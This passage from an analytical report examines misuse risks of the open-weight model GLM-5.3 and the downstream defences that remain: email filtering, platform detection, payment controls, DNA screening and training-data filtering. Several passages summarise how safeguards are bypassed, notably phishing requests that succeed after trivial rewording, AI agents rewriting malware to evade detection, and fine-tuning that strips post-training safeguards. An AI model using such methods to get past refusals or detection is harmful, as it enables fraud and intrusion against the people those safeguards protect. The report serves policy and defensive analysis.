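Stamos was about right on the timing. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after he spoke, and the model slightly outscored the leading closed models on Z.ai's own test of finding flaws. His claim about the consequences was broader than the evidence supports. Running a model this large takes expensive machines, which many gangs would have to rent, and the model's results on long attacks suggest that an unskilled user would often get stuck.

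Local use also removes only the provider's record. An intruder still leaves evidence on the victim's computers and on the machines used for the attack. Investigators identified the man in Addis Ababa from files on a server that he had taken over and was using for attacks, and where he had also edited his CV. They would have found the same files if he had been using a local model. A more careful attacker could leave too little evidence elsewhere to be identified without the provider's record.

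In October, Lambert pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He contrasted this with predictions such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. But Lambert also expected a clear increase in incidents, so even a large rise in ransomware would have been compatible with his claim. A month is also a short time for gangs to adopt a new tool and for investigators to identify what they used.

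Later in October, a run of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab, became public, and people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert then wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not be the right word. He gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability, but still rejected the most alarming language. He also said he isn't a security expert.

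### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

The best evidence that an outsider could put GLM-5.3 to serious use comes from an experiment at Epoch AI. Software makers often publish a fix in their source code before users receive it, and a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this for all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information public at the time. The result was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

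Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after the team had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier trials. The team spent a similar sum on Chrome without achieving a successful attack. The researchers had relied on an additional flaw, which they reported to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Lambert points out that a real attacker would also have to get people to visit the page.

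The experiment tested GLM-5.3 on hosted services, not on local machines. Ament and colleagues paid companies, including Z.ai, to run the model. These providers could have seen the requests, but none of them blocked anything. The team had presented the work as a security exercise, but say it otherwise looked the same as a real attack. The experiment therefore shows what the model can do and how little its hosts did to stop it. A local user would have had the same abilities, with no risk that a host might start checking.

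The release also shows that closed and open models can add to each other's effects. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Each published patch protects the people who install it quickly, but an attacker with a capable local model can study it before others install it. Some of the danger from GLM-5.3 therefore depends on how fast software makers deliver patches, which no AI company controls.

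### What the October disclosures measure

A disclosure is a report of a flaw, often made so that the software's maker can fix it. Counting disclosures as harm would make successful defence look like failure. The Firefox flaw that Epoch AI reported added to October's total but made users safer. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were overstretched that month. That strain is closer to a measure of harm, but he sees it partly as a sign that the system is working.

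The wave also can't be attributed to open-weight models alone. The defenders' programme for Mythos Preview had found about four times as many flaws as Z.ai and its partners had reported by August. Those totals don't show which models found the flaws disclosed in October, and the two programmes may have counted differently. But they make it hard to argue that keeping GLM-5.3 closed would have prevented the wave. Keeping it closed might still have reduced the number of attackers who could use the flaws afterwards, which matters more.

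### What the number of known attacks can show

According to Blanco, who relied on Lambert's first article, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. That period is less than six weeks long and ends before most of Black October. Axios mentioned a possibly comparable attack in August, an automated one on Taiwan's government in which the security company Dream found open-source AI agents. But an open-source agent program can send requests to a hosted model, and this attack came to light before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

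As with Anthropic's finding of no malicious hacking on Fable and Mythos, how much a count of zero shows depends on the chance of detecting each case. If, as a hypothetical, investigators had a 2 percent chance of publicly tying any one attack to GLM-5.3 within the period, 30 attacks would leave no confirmed case about 55 percent of the time, and 150 attacks about 5 percent of the time. A count of zero would then be good evidence against hundreds of attacks but almost no evidence against a few dozen. If the chance were 20 percent, 30 attacks would leave no confirmed case only about once in 800 times. Investigators would have to estimate the actual chance before anyone could read much into the count, and for local use it is probably low.

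Confirmed cases would be hard to interpret too. The first ones are likely to involve people who paid a company to run the model, because such a company may keep records, as in the DeepSeek extortion case. Those cases would show that criminals find GLM-5.3 useful, but not that they needed a model they could run without a provider. Even a proven local attack would not show whether the attacker could have done the same with a stolen key to a hosted model. The attacks most likely to represent harm added by the release are those that current hosted safeguards would have blocked and that the attackers had no other way of carrying out.

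Researchers could look for an effect of GLM-5.3's release in incident records, even without knowing which model each attacker used. If GLM-5.3 made it easier to exploit published patches, the time between a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes should have shortened after the end of August, especially for software that skilled attackers used to ignore. But the records would not fully separate GLM-5.3's effect from that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, within weeks of GLM-5.3's weights.

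## Detection by social platforms and email providers

Developers can't oversee how people use models on their own computers, but fraudulent emails still have to reach mailboxes, and propaganda still has to reach readers. Email providers and social platforms can check these messages and posts without knowing which model wrote them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also led the study that set out the marginal-risk test, think most defences against misuse belong at this point. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that a model usually can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because the harm depends on what the user does with the answer. A phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords or installing malware, may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The danger is in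 the linked page, which the model never receives. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that most models refused open requests for a phishing email, but a trivial change of wording was enough to get one. Propaganda poses a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading stories on social media had about 50 times the effect of false ones, so even a model that never wrote anything false would be useful to a propagandist.

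Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual abuse images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also acknowledge that the provider of a hosted model can look back over hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with an attack that has already happened, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. Their argument is therefore stronger against relying on refusal training than against provider-side measures. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but rejects any blanket rule about where safeguards belong.

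They acknowledge that downstream defences place a large burden on everyone else. For example, people can no longer treat a realistic video as evidence that something happened.

### What an email provider can check

Sender authentication tests whether a message comes from the address it shows. The owner of a domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its email and a key for checking the digital signature on each message. The receiving provider checks each message against the list and key, and can reject any that fail. This stops strangers from sending email from the bank's own address, however well a model writes it. Criminals can still register a similar-looking domain or break into a real account, and messages sent either way pass the test.

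Sender reputation is a record of how a domain or server has behaved. A domain looks suspicious if it was registered yesterday or suddenly sends 50 times its usual amount of email. A stolen account keeps its owner's good reputation, at least until recipients start complaining.

Providers also check links against lists of known malicious sites, and they open attachments in an isolated system to see what the files do. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first three months of 2026, and 78 percent of all email threats relied on a link. A provider can check a link again when the user clicks on it, and can remove a delivered message from mailboxes if it later turns out to be malicious.

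The last type of evidence is volume. If ten thousand mailboxes receive the same unfamiliar message within an hour, the provider can block the remaining copies once a few people report it.

AI weakens filters that look for repeated text. Heiding and Lermen (2025) point out in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that a criminal can generate thousands of differently worded emails that all do the same job, none of which will match known text. A filter can still count how many messages come from one server or lead to one website. Changing the wording is almost free, whereas new domains, servers and stolen accounts take money or effort.

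Many email programs at first blocked the ordinary spam that Heiding, Lermen and colleagues prepared for their 2024 trial, often because its text or links matched spam that people had already reported. The researchers gradually revised the message until every program they tested accepted it.

A provider could instead have a language model judge each message. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25 percent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are far too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A model that wrongly flagged 15 percent of legitimate emails, which is too many for a usable filter, would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on 18.

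Heiding and Lermen doubt that this approach will hold up against attackers. An honest message and a fraudulent one can have identical wording, and criminals can test their drafts on the same model until one passes. Heiding and Lermen put more trust in verifying the sender.

### A phishing campaign disguised with AI

Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) describes a case in which the other checks worked. On 18 August 2025, attackers used a small business's hacked email account to send a fake file-sharing notice. The attachment was named to look like a PDF but was an image file containing code. Opening it led to a page that asked visitors to prove they were human, and then very likely to a fake sign-in page.

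The attackers had disguised the code as a chart of business results and hidden its instructions in long strings of words such as "revenue" and "shares". Microsoft concluded that a language model had probably written the code, because it had overly long names, generic comments and an unnecessarily complex structure.

Microsoft's filter blocked the campaign because the sender had addressed the email to itself and hidden the real recipients, the file type didn't match the file name, and the link led to a domain that Microsoft already associated with phishing. This evidence had little to do with who wrote the code. Hiding what the file did also counted against the attackers, since honest senders rarely do that.

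This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well, but it is one small campaign, and Microsoft was writing about its own product. A company can't publish a similar account of a campaign that its filter missed. The attackers also made the campaign easier to detect by using a known domain.

How well a filter protects people also depends on who runs it. In a comparison published in June, Microsoft (2026) reported that between February and April its filter missed 59 percent fewer serious threats than the next-best product of one type. Microsoft has an interest in this result, but if the result is right, that product's customers received about 2.4 times as many dangerous emails per person.

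### When the email arrives

Researchers have also tested how people respond to AI-written phishing emails. They deliberately bypass the filters in these trials, so the results measure the harm when filtering fails, not how often it fails.

In the 2024 trial by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 101 people received one of four kinds of email. Of those who got ordinary spam, 12 percent clicked the link, compared with 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for emails that an AI system researched and wrote alone, and 56 percent for emails where a person could correct the system's work. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 54 and 56 percent is not meaningful, but the gap between 12 and 54 percent is hard to explain by chance. Researching and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the fully automated system needed no human time and cost about four cents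 per email.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial, which is also more relevant to local models. They assumed that the attacker wanted secrecy, so they ran open-weight models on their own machines to look through public information about a university's employees and write personal emails to 3,310 of them. No provider could have noticed this work. (They did use a hosted model, GPT-4o, to write invented examples for fine-tuning the local ones.)

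| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 3.7% |
| Personal, written by local models | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by a researcher | 24.2% |

The models' advantage came from personalisation, since a generic email did no better when a model wrote it. The human researcher did best but needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails. The models' emails cost about three cents each. The university had warned employees that a phishing exercise was coming, so click rates in a real attack could be higher.

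Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of the volunteers clicked at least once. In the user study from *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers found AI-written emails less suspicious than real examples of phishing. They were least suspicious when the message was personal and the sender seemed credible, which is a reason to verify senders automatically.

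A filter can therefore block the same share of phishing emails as before and still let more harm through. Suppose it blocks 80 percent of 1,000 phishing emails, so that 200 arrive. At the click rates in the university trial, about eight people would click if the emails were generic and 20 if they were personalized. To bring clicks back down to eight, the filter would have to block about 92 percent of the personalized emails. It would have to block an even larger share if easier writing also led criminals to send more emails.

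Criminals can also move to channels with weaker checks. Microsoft detected fewer phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026 (about 7.6 billion), but its *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that malicious calls on Microsoft Teams had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June.

### Fake accounts and fake newsrooms

Social platforms look for groups of accounts that secretly work together. These accounts may have been created in the same week, may connect from the same devices, or may share the same links within minutes of each other. A platform can find these patterns without deciding whether any post is true. If a model words every post differently, a search for copied text fails, but the platform can still compare creation dates, devices and shared links.

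The network of about 70 fake news sites described in Anthropic's September 2026 report left many such traces. Its operator, the French advertising agency LKM Company, registered the sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and put them on shared infrastructure. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. Most of the fake accounts were created in June and July 2025. On 11 September, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

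X could see when the accounts were created and when they posted, while Anthropic could see how the content was produced. One customer had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which was probably the best evidence that the network was a commercial service. Someone who only read the sites would take a left-wing one and a right-wing one for rivals.

Neither view was complete. Anthropic couldn't establish who had paid for the articles, and it didn't stop the network before the sites had published at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages. Its report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025, so the disruption came at least eleven weeks after the three-minute burst. The sites' public behaviour could have exposed them earlier, and it would have been just as visible if LKM had used a local model.

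Operators can hide some of these traces. A Turkish company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The platform made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and regularly changed their network addresses. A coding model can do much of the work these measures require.

Most of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report reached few real people. This may reflect detection by platforms, Anthropic's bans or dull content, and the report doesn't provide a way to separate these causes. The operations with the widest reach used state media, including radio and television. Searching for fake accounts doesn't help there, because Sputnik and RT publish under their own names. It also helps little if the platform is unwilling to act. Some of the Iranian material circulated on Eitaa, a messaging service inside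 Iran, through channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards.

### Known images and new ones

Platforms detect images of child sexual abuse most reliably by matching them to known images. They convert each uploaded picture into a short code, called a hash, and compare it with the hashes of images that investigators have already confirmed as abuse. Matching rarely flags an innocent picture, and it also finds slightly altered copies because resizing or compressing a picture changes its hash little.

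A newly generated image, like a new photograph, has no code on the list. An offender with a local model can make a thousand images, and none of them will match. Once someone finds and confirms one, platforms can stop people from sharing copies, but this doesn't help them find the next image.

Classifiers can flag images that nobody has seen before because they analyse what the picture shows, but they make more mistakes, such as flagging family photographs of small children in the bath. Because abusive uploads are rare, most flags can be wrong, as with a provider's classifiers. A wrongful report to the police can do serious harm. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security and policy, supports a focus on downstream defences but describes detection of AI-generated abuse images as imperfect and much other malicious content as impossible to detect reliably.

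A provenance mark records how an image was made, and can be a signed statement stored in the file or a faint pattern in the picture itself. Marks help identify images from companies that add them, but people can remove a signed statement, even by accident, by taking a screenshot. Someone with a local model can usually skip the step that adds a mark, so an unmarked image could have come from anywhere. Marks are more useful to honest users, such as a newspaper that wants to show where its photographs came from.

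For sexual images of adults, the harm depends on consent. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed non-consensual images, alongside child abuse images, as an exception to their argument. They changed this after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person in the picture consented. A platform can learn this from a complaint and then use matching to block further copies.

None of these tools detects an image that an offender makes at home and never uploads. This is a large gap because these offenders favour local models partly for their privacy.

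### A Russian espionage campaign from two sides

In July, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign called CaptiveCrunch, in which a group within Midnight Blizzard redirected the internet traffic of people using hotel Wi-Fi. The campaign was part of the Russian operation that Anthropic described in September.

Microsoft saw some of the travellers receive fake update notices that installed malware, which could record what they typed, switch on the camera and copy their files. Others received instructions to enter a code on Microsoft's real sign-in page, which gave the hackers access to their accounts. An email filter could not have stopped the attack because it came through the hotel's network, and travellers who checked the sign-in page's address would have found that it was genuine.

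Microsoft was still investigating how the hackers had got into the hotels' networks. Many of the networks used similar equipment and management systems, and Microsoft suspected that the hackers had access to a shared service. Anthropic later reported that the hackers had broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and had used administrators' login details to redirect the traffic.

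The two companies also had different evidence that the hackers used AI. Microsoft noticed that they revised their malware quickly, and that one program contained careful comments explaining how it avoided particular Microsoft detections. It inferred that a model might have written the program. Anthropic could see AI agents rewriting the malware to avoid detection. It warns that capable attackers could, at least in theory, now get past traditional detection faster than defenders can update it. A search for known code fails when the code keeps changing, and AI exposes the same weakness in email filters. But the malware still has to steal passwords and send them somewhere, and defenders can look for that behaviour.

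Anthropic could also see targets beyond the hotels. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, took over WhatsApp accounts and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

Microsoft's and Anthropic's accounts aren't independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic refers to Microsoft's report, so nobody can tell how much Microsoft or Anthropic would have found alone. If the hackers had used a local model, Microsoft would still have had the malware and the fake update pages, but investigators might have learned about the Wi-Fi companies and the other victims much later, or never.

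### Two layers of defence

A simple example shows how much a platform's checks can make up for the loss of a provider's. Suppose people try to produce and send 1,000 harmful messages with a hosted model. The provider stops 50 percent, and the platform stops 80 percent of what remains:

share that gets through = (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 10 percent

If the same people use a local model, only the platform's check is left, and 20 percent of the messages get through, twice as many as before. To get back to 10 percent, the platform would have to stop 90 percent by itself, instead of 80.

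This calculation assumes that the platform is equally good at catching messages the provider stops and messages the provider misses. In practice, the same messages may get past both. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 messages are crude and 500 are careful. The provider stops 80 percent of the crude ones and 20 percent of the careful ones, or half overall. The platform stops 95 percent of the crude ones and 65 percent of the careful ones, or 80 percent overall. With both layers, 5 crude messages and 140 careful ones get through.

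| How the two layers' failures overlap | Get through with both layers | Get through without the provider |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | 100 | 200 |
| Both do worse on careful messages | 145 | 200 |
| The provider stops only what the platform would catch anyway | 200 | 200 |
| The provider stops everything the platform would miss | 0 | 200 |

The loss from local use can therefore range from nothing to all 200 messages, even though each layer's overall success rate stays the same. To tell which case applies, someone would have to follow the same messages through both layers, because counting how much each layer blocks is not enough.

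An AI provider and a platform are more likely to miss the same messages when both judge the same thing. If each uses a language model to decide whether a text looks suspicious, a fluent and ordinary-looking email will probably pass both. Their failures overlap less when they have different evidence. In one of Heiding and Lermen's tests, the request stated that the goal was to scam people, but the resulting email only offered free coffee. Meta's model wrote the email, though a provider could have stopped it by reading the request. An email filter would have had to rely on the sender and the link.

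The layers can also make each other more effective. Anthropic gave other companies a list of the fake news sites and their accounts on X, which makes the sites and accounts easier to find and remove. If a platform's 80 percent success rate depends partly on such tips, it will fall when attackers move to local models. At 75 percent, 250 of the 1,000 messages would get through, two and a half times as many as with both layers.

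## Payment networks and other services that harm passes through

A scam message that gets past an email filter usually does little damage until the victim sends money. The money moves through a bank, a card company or a cryptocurrency exchange, and any of these can stop the payment. They judge the payment itself, so they don't need to know whether a person, a hosted model or a local model wrote the message.

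### How a bank checks a payment

A bank gives each payment a risk score as the customer makes it. The score can reflect the amount, the age of the receiving account, whether the customer has paid that account before, and whether the device is familiar. If the score is high, the bank can show a warning, hold the payment or phone the customer. British banks also compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account, a check called Confirmation of Payee.

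These checks stop a lot of unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment, for example with stolen card details. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, puts the amount stopped in 2025 at £1.68 billion, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take.

Authorised fraud is harder to recognise because the criminal persuades the customer to make the payment, so the right person is using the right device and password. The customer may also be determined to go ahead. Bank staff then have to talk them out of a false belief, which is harder if a chatbot has reinforced it through weeks of convincing messages.

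Some warning signs have nothing to do with computers. In April 2025, two customers told staff at a British bank branch that they had paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work and now had to pay another £15,000. The roofers were waiting outside in their van. The staff called the police, who arrested the roofers. British banks train branch staff to spot such cases, and UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025.

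Criminals also need accounts to receive the money. The owner of such an account is called a money mule, and may be an accomplice or another victim. Banks look for accounts that suddenly receive large sums from strangers and quickly send them on. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a person in Missouri who sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account while trying to buy a property. The FBI had the account frozen. Its owner was also a scam victim, and had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the money.

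The FBI tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 such cases in 2025 and froze $679 million of it, or 58 percent. The frozen sum equals only about 3 percent of all losses reported to the centre that year. Speed matters because a mule can empty an account within hours.

AI can also weaken these controls. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that criminals use deepfakes and invented identities to pass the checks for opening an account. A bank can still see how the account is used afterwards.

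### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, about 2 percent of all complaints. Losses in these cases came to $893 million, about 4 percent of all losses, and $632 million of that was from investment scams.

These figures depend on what victims noticed, and the FBI thinks many don't realise that AI was involved. For example, victims of business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, attributed only 1 percent of their losses to AI. Language models write such emails well and cheaply, so the true share is probably higher.

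INTERPOL (2026) gives a much more alarming figure, reporting that fraud using AI is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud. The gangs that use AI may also be larger and better organised, so this doesn't show that AI caused the difference. Neither organisation's figure separates local models from hosted ones.

### The British reimbursement rule

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse many victims of authorised fraud. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. They can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a customer who was too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

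An invented example shows how this changes a bank's incentives. Suppose a customer is about to send £4,000, the chance of a scam is 2 percent, and a phone call would prevent half of such scams:

expected saving = 0.02 × £4,000 × 0.5 = £40

If a call costs £10 and saves £40 on average, it is worth making, but a bank that never reimburses customers gets none of that saving. Under the reimbursement rule, the sending bank saves £20, which more than covers the call. This calculation leaves out the inconvenience to honest customers, who would receive 49 of every 50 calls.

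The rule changed incentives even more for receiving firms, which had generally paid nothing before. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP* [authorised push payment] *Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the Payment Systems Regulator, found that firms had improved their monitoring of incoming payments and their searches for mule accounts. One firm said the rule was the main reason it invested in new detection models and a system for holding risky payments.

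Losses to these scams over Britain's main instant payment system were about 21 percent, or £73 million, lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023. Firms reimbursed 65 percent of losses, up from 54 percent. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* gives a reimbursement rate of 97 percent, but that rate counts only claims the rule covers.

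Payment Expert (2026), citing UK Finance, reports that losses to authorised fraud rose 19 percent in 2025, to £576.4 million, which seems to contradict the fall. The main difference is that UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim paid. Victims of investment scams can take more than a year to realise what has happened, so many claims closed in 2025 were probably for scams that predated the rule. Because of this delay, the evaluation also can't yet show what happened to investment scams.

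The regulator attributes the whole fall to its policy, while Frontier Economics says only that the rule was a key cause. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there were no unaffected firms to compare them with. The best evidence for an effect is that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23 percent. The firms with the most fraud had the most to lose under the rule, but they also had the most room to improve, and unusually high rates often fall somewhat without any new policy.

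Some criminals may have moved to other payment routes. Losses to international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already rising before the rule. Displacement can therefore undermine payment controls, much as it undermines bans on hosted models.

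It also affects whether the rule was worth its cost. Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If Frontier Economics adds to this an expected £18 million from scams that victims hadn't yet reported, and attributes the whole £39 million rise in international scams to the rule, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. The rule probably didn't cause the whole rise, and authorised fraud might have grown without it. The rule probably reduced fraud, but it is less certain that its benefits exceeded its costs.

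### Card companies and AI image sites

Payment companies can also refuse to serve a business altogether. A website that accepts cards usually uses a processor, which must follow the rules of networks such as Visa and Mastercard. A processor that keeps a merchant who breaks those rules risks being penalized or losing its own access to the network. It may therefore drop a merchant that causes many problems and brings in little revenue.

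Civitai, a site for sharing image models, lost its payment processor in May 2025. The site sold an online currency that people spent on generating images, and 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people used the site to make sexual content without the subjects' consent. Civitai had banned some adult content and restricted images of real people at the processor's request, but the processor still dropped it. Customers could no longer buy the currency or new memberships by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

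Civitai then banned models of real people. The company said the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", as quoted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure.

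This pressure worked quickly, and sites went further than they had after 404 Media's reporting alone. It works against any business that sells fake nude images, because the business has to collect payment, although some can switch to cryptocurrency. It doesn't affect someone who makes the images for free with a model they already have at home.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some harms depend on physical materials, which a model can't supply. A person who used a local model to plan work on a dangerous virus might still need to order custom DNA. The company that makes it can compare the order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and can check who the customer is and whether the order fits their work.

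In the United States, companies have done much of this screening voluntarily. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says many leading American biotechnology firms already apply such standards. That still leaves gaps, which matter more here than in banking because a bank that misses one scam in ten still prevents most of the losses, while one missed order could contribute to an epidemic. Suppose, for illustration, that companies with 90 percent of sales screen their orders. A buyer could still avoid screening by looking for a company that doesn't do it.

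The U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. According to PolicyRisk's summary (2026), the rules would require companies to screen orders, verify customers' identities, help detect orders split between suppliers and submit to audits. Fines could reach $750,000.

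In April, the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) listed no action on the bill after its introduction. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) call the bill a practical first step for a country that "still lacks clear, accountable oversight for biological risks".

Even a complete system would cover only plans that need synthetic DNA. It would do nothing about explosives, for example, or about a poison made from ordinary chemicals. Those materials come from other suppliers, who would need their own checks.

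### Which harms have to pass through a service

Downstream controls can replace a model provider's controls only if the harm passes through a service that is able to refuse and recognises the harm early enough to prevent it.

| Harm | Service that could refuse | When it could act |
|---|---|---|
| Scams for money | Bank, card company or cryptocurrency exchange | Before the victim loses money |
| Sites selling fake nude images | Payment processor | Before further sales, but after the first images exist |
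| Biological weapons that need synthetic DNA | DNA supplier | Before delivery |
| Ransomware | Cryptocurrency exchange, for the ransom | After the break-in |
| Blackmail with sexual images | Messaging service, or payment company if the victim pays | Often after the threat |
| Harassment of one person | Messaging service or phone company | Usually after a complaint |
| Break-in to an unpatched system to steal data | Often none | Only the victim's own defences can stop it |
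| Private creation of abuse images | None, if nobody shares or sells them | Never |

Fraud has to produce a payment, so it is the best case for relying on downstream controls, but some payments are much easier to stop than others. More than 70 percent of the AI-related losses in the FBI report involved cryptocurrency. A bank may see a customer's transfer to an exchange, but it cannot recall the coins after the customer sends them to a criminal.

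Blackmail with sexual images is harder to detect from payments because the sums are often small. The FBI received more than 11,000 reports of such blackmail from people under 20 in 2025, with average losses of about $115. A bank would have little reason to question a teenager's payment of that size, and blocking it wouldn't remove the image or the threat.

Blocking ransom payments would make ransomware less profitable and might prevent later attacks, but the current victim's computers would still be locked. The $32 million in ransomware losses reported to the FBI normally excludes lost business, time and equipment, so it is a poor measure of the total damage.

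Harassment may involve no money. The FBI recorded 763 complaints of harassment or stalking that mentioned AI, with losses of $1.4 million, but that sum reflects little of what the victims went through. A messaging service could act on a complaint, but by then a single fake image sent to the victim's employer may have done the damage.

An intruder can connect directly to an unpatched system. Internet companies carry the traffic but don't normally inspect it for attacks, and the intruder may never need to sell or publish what he steals. For this harm and for privately made abuse images, the model's provider may be the only outside company that could intervene beforehand. Losing provider-side controls therefore matters most for the harms in the last rows of the table, provided that the local model is capable enough and that hosted safeguards would have stopped the user.

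### Who pays, and who gets blocked

Moving controls downstream also moves their costs downstream. Under the British rule, payment firms pay for reimbursement and most new checks, and victims bear any unreimbursed losses. The developer of a model that a scammer used pays nothing under the rule, whether the model was hosted or local.

It also does not charge the companies that carried the scam to the victim. UK Finance reports that 66 percent of authorised fraud begins online and another 17 percent through telecoms, and it wants technology and telecom companies to contribute. Banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but the argument has some merit because a platform can remove a fraudulent advertisement before anyone sees it. In one trial, a large platform detected 30 percent more fraudulent advertisements using intelligence from UK Finance.

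The costs also fall unevenly among payment firms. Total reimbursement stayed about the same after the rule because higher reimbursement rates offset lower fraud, but one firm's added reimbursement cost equalled 2.6 percent of its revenue. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that the rule had driven firms out of the market, although some worried that firms would stop serving higher-risk customers. The Payment Systems Regulator planned to consult on changes in December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

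Extra checks delay or refuse some honest customers' payments. Firms have concentrated these checks on riskier payments, such as those going abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and Frontier Economics found little evidence of wider harm so far. A bank that wrongly holds a payment can usually release it after a phone call.

A processor's mistake can do far more damage, because it can end a lawful business's card sales. A few companies handle most online payments, so the business may not find another processor. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* contrasts pressure on Civitai, where people used models to harm others, with pressure on Itch.io, a store for independent games.

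Processors' decisions can also be inconsistent. Stripe, a large payment company, dropped WishTender, a gift-list site popular with sex workers. But 404 Media found that the company was still processing payments for Civitai and Mage Space, where users made millions of pornographic AI images, even though Stripe's policy prohibited pornography.

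## What a developer can do before releasing weights

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can retrain the model, or delay or cancel the release. After release, the precautions it has taken have to work no matter who uses the model or how they alter it.

For this reason, Tse and colleagues advise developers to judge an open-weight model by the most capability a well-resourced group could get from it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves as released. They also recommend a lower danger threshold than for hosted models, where account checks and monitoring reduce the risk. A level of hacking ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may therefore be too high for an open-weight one.

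The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) identifies two measures as the most important. Curating the training data lowers the risk of a release, and audits with full access to the model measure that risk.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A jailbreak can't extract facts that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how long such ignorance lasts by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which amounted to about 8 percent of the main training documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

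The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions on harmless biology close to the dangerous kind. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered one, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps (weight updates). The filtered models withstood this, while safeguards added after training had failed under less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

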